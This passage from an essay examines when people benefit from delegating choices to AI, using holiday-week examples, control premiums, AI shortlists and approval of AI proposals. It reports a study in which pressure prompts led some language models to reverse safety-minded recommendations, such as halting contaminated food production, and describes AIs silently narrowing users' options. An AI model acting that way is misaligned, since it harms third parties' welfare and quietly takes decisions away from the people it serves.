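Suppose the worker's own choice would bring her a week worth 90 points, and the AI's choice a week worth 100. If her control premium is *p*, she should delegate when

*100 > 90 + p*

which means when *p* is below 10. With a premium of 5, choosing for herself is worth 95 and she should delegate. With a premium of 15, it is worth 105 and she should keep the choice, although she will get a worse week. If she dislikes choosing and has a premium of −5, she should delegate to any AI that can find her a week worth more than 85.

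The published estimates fall on both sides of this break-even point. Freundt and colleagues found a premium of 5.0%, which is 4.5 points on her 90 and favours the AI. Bartling and colleagues found 16.7%, which is 15 points and favours choosing for herself.

Both figures come from laboratory tasks with lotteries or joint projects, small sums of money and a human delegate, so the premium for an AI that picks someone's holiday could be quite different. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what the worker would need to know than for making the decision.

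A premium affects the decision in the same way as a fee for the delegate, and Herrmann and colleagues give an example with a fee. The box now holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Alice would lose money on average by opening it, so on her own she keeps it shut and gets nothing. Bob is cautious and can again rule out one value. Under the paper's rules, he would earn her an average of $22.92.

The paper concludes that Alice should hire Bob even for a fee of $50, but that is more money than he brings in. The error comes from its scoring method, which subtracts the fee from the contents of the box and then gives Bob credit for leaving the less attractive box shut. Alice should pay him at most $22.92, or $12.92 if she would also give up $10 to decide for herself.

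### Narrowing the menu

In the fourth case, the AI shows the worker three of the ten free weeks and she picks July. Leaving out the other seven does her no harm if she would never have wanted them, and it may save her some trouble. In Kreps's formula, removing options that the person wouldn't choose in any mood doesn't lower the value of a menu.

But suppose the AI shows her only September and two weeks in November. She picks September, which is worth 200 francs to her, and never learns that July was available. Nobody overruled her, but the AI had already ruled out seven weeks, leaving her to rule out only two. She may also be pleased with September because she picked it. In an experiment by Sharot and colleagues, people came to like destinations that they only believed they had chosen. If the AI is so sure of her tastes that it shows her only July, it has made the choice for her.

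Buijsman and colleagues discuss a hiring manager who uses an AI to cut 250 applicants to five or six, whom she then interviews. She chooses whom to hire, but the AI has already rejected about 98% of the applicants. If the AI has a bias she would never accept, her decision goes against her values without her knowing.

The company that makes an AI can also influence which options it favours. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, gave four language models 20 business dilemmas. Each offered one option that fitted the aims AI companies typically train for, such as safety, honesty or privacy, and another that served the firm's interests. In one dilemma, tests on a food product show contamination below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either halt production or continue and monitor it.

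Park then added a sentence or two to put pressure on the model, for example by saying that the firm was close to bankruptcy, and counted how often a model that had favoured the first option now chose the second in most of its 50 runs.

| Model | Recommendations that pressure reversed |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before instruction tuning | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after instruction tuning | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 25.0% |
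| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7% |

The two versions of Llama have the same architecture, so the difference between them comes from later training, which the user doesn't control. The models also differed by subject. In dilemmas about third parties' welfare, pressure reversed 78% of GPT's recommendations and 11% of Claude's. Park argues that when a firm chooses an AI supplier, it partly chooses which trade-offs it can still negotiate, and that whoever proposes the options can hold real authority while a manager keeps the formal right to approve them.

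The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Park measured recommendations, not shortlists, and nobody had to choose from what the models offered. Park also used deliberately simple prompts and small models from 2024 and 2025. A model that won't recommend selling increasingly contaminated food may also be what a customer wants. Still, two workers with the same tastes could see different weeks, without knowing it, because their firms use different AI systems.

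If someone picks July from an AI's shortlist, the outcome can be the same as if she had picked it from all ten weeks, provided the missing weeks could never have mattered to her. Otherwise she has a reason to prefer the full list, even in a year when July is on both.

### Approving a proposal

In the last case, the AI proposes July and the worker approves it. Whether this is as good as choosing July herself depends largely on whether she would have rejected a bad proposal.

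Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, define delegation to an AI as adopting what it produces in a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. Under this definition, someone who clicks "approve" on a consequential decision without thinking has delegated it. They warn that human approval can become a rubber stamp when the machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default. They accept that there isn't enough evidence to say how common such delegation is.

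The study of medical proxies offers a little evidence on approval. In 19 of the 75 cases, the AI recommended the opposite of what the participant had just decided. Participants kept their own decision in ten of these and agreed with the AI in nine.

The AI's reasons may have helped participants see what they wanted. If so, approving its advice was their own choice, and possibly a better one than their first. One participant said the AI gave her words for what she was feeling. But participants may also have deferred to a fluent explanation, and we can't tell from the study which happened.

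We know about these nine cases only because Sim and colleagues had participants decide before seeing the recommendation, to reduce undue trust in the AI. If participants had seen the recommendation first, all nine would have looked like ordinary agreement.

Buijsman and colleagues recommend something similar called positive friction, meaning small obstacles that make people stop and reflect. They also suggest giving the person and the AI separate tasks. In a Swedish breast-screening study they describe, a radiologist and an AI read each scan independently, and the patient had further tests if either flagged a possible cancer. The radiologist kept her skills and never had to approve the AI's reading.

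The worker could write down the week she wants before opening the AI's proposal. If she writes July and the AI also proposes July, she has chosen it just as she would have without the AI. But this doesn't help someone who wanted to avoid the work of choosing. For her, approving the AI's proposal of July is much the same as being given July because the AI predicted she would want it, and she may like July better because she didn't have to choose it herself.

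### What ratings of results can't teach

An AI might learn how to serve the staff from their ratings of past holidays. If it is given only the weeks they took off and the ratings, it can't learn how much they value choosing the weeks themselves.

If the AI has booked every week itself, the value of choosing never affects a rating. A worker who would pay 20 francs to choose and one who would pay 10 francs to avoid choosing could give identical ratings to every holiday.

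If staff chose some of the weeks, the AI can draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose a colleague also values July at 300 francs and June at 330, but would pay 40 francs to choose. In the past, she chose all her July weeks herself and the AI booked all her June weeks. If her ratings reflect everything she enjoyed, July scores 300 + 40 = 340 and June scores 330. The AI concludes that she prefers July and books it for her, but a July she didn't choose is worth only 300 francs to her. She would have been better off with June, or with July if she had chosen it herself.

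Recording who chose would help only if she and the AI sometimes chose the same week. If she always picks July and the AI always picks June, the data can't separate her preference for July from her preference for choosing. Even if the AI knew that she valued choosing at 40 francs, it could provide that value only by letting her choose.

Menu dependence causes a similar problem. Sen's fruit lover would rate mangoes above apples whenever a host gave him one. An AI that had learned this from his ratings might take the last mango from the basket on his behalf, which he would not have done himself.

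One participant in the proxy study wanted CPR in most of the situations, although she believed it seldom works. She wanted her children to know that someone had tried, so they wouldn't feel guilty. An AI that had learned only from ratings of survival and suffering would probably have advised against CPR.

Herrmann and colleagues suggest that, where the stakes are low, people could learn whether to delegate by sometimes deciding for themselves, sometimes letting the AI decide, and comparing the results. What they learned would depend on what they compared. Take the worker whose own choice of weeks is worth 90, plus a premium of 15 for choosing them herself, and whose AI finds weeks worth 100. She will learn to delegate if she rates only the weeks (100 against 90), but to choose for herself if she rates her satisfaction with the whole arrangement (105 against 100).

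Developers can train an AI on how it reaches a result as well as on the result itself. For example, someone who rates a whole conversation can mark down an AI that decided without asking the user. But a rater who isn't the user has to guess whether the user wanted to be asked.

An AI can also learn what people want from the choices they make, but those choices are becoming less independent of AI. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that future systems will learn from people whose behaviour earlier systems have influenced. If the worker had always chosen from shortlists that left out July, an AI that learned from her choices would have no reason to think she wanted July.
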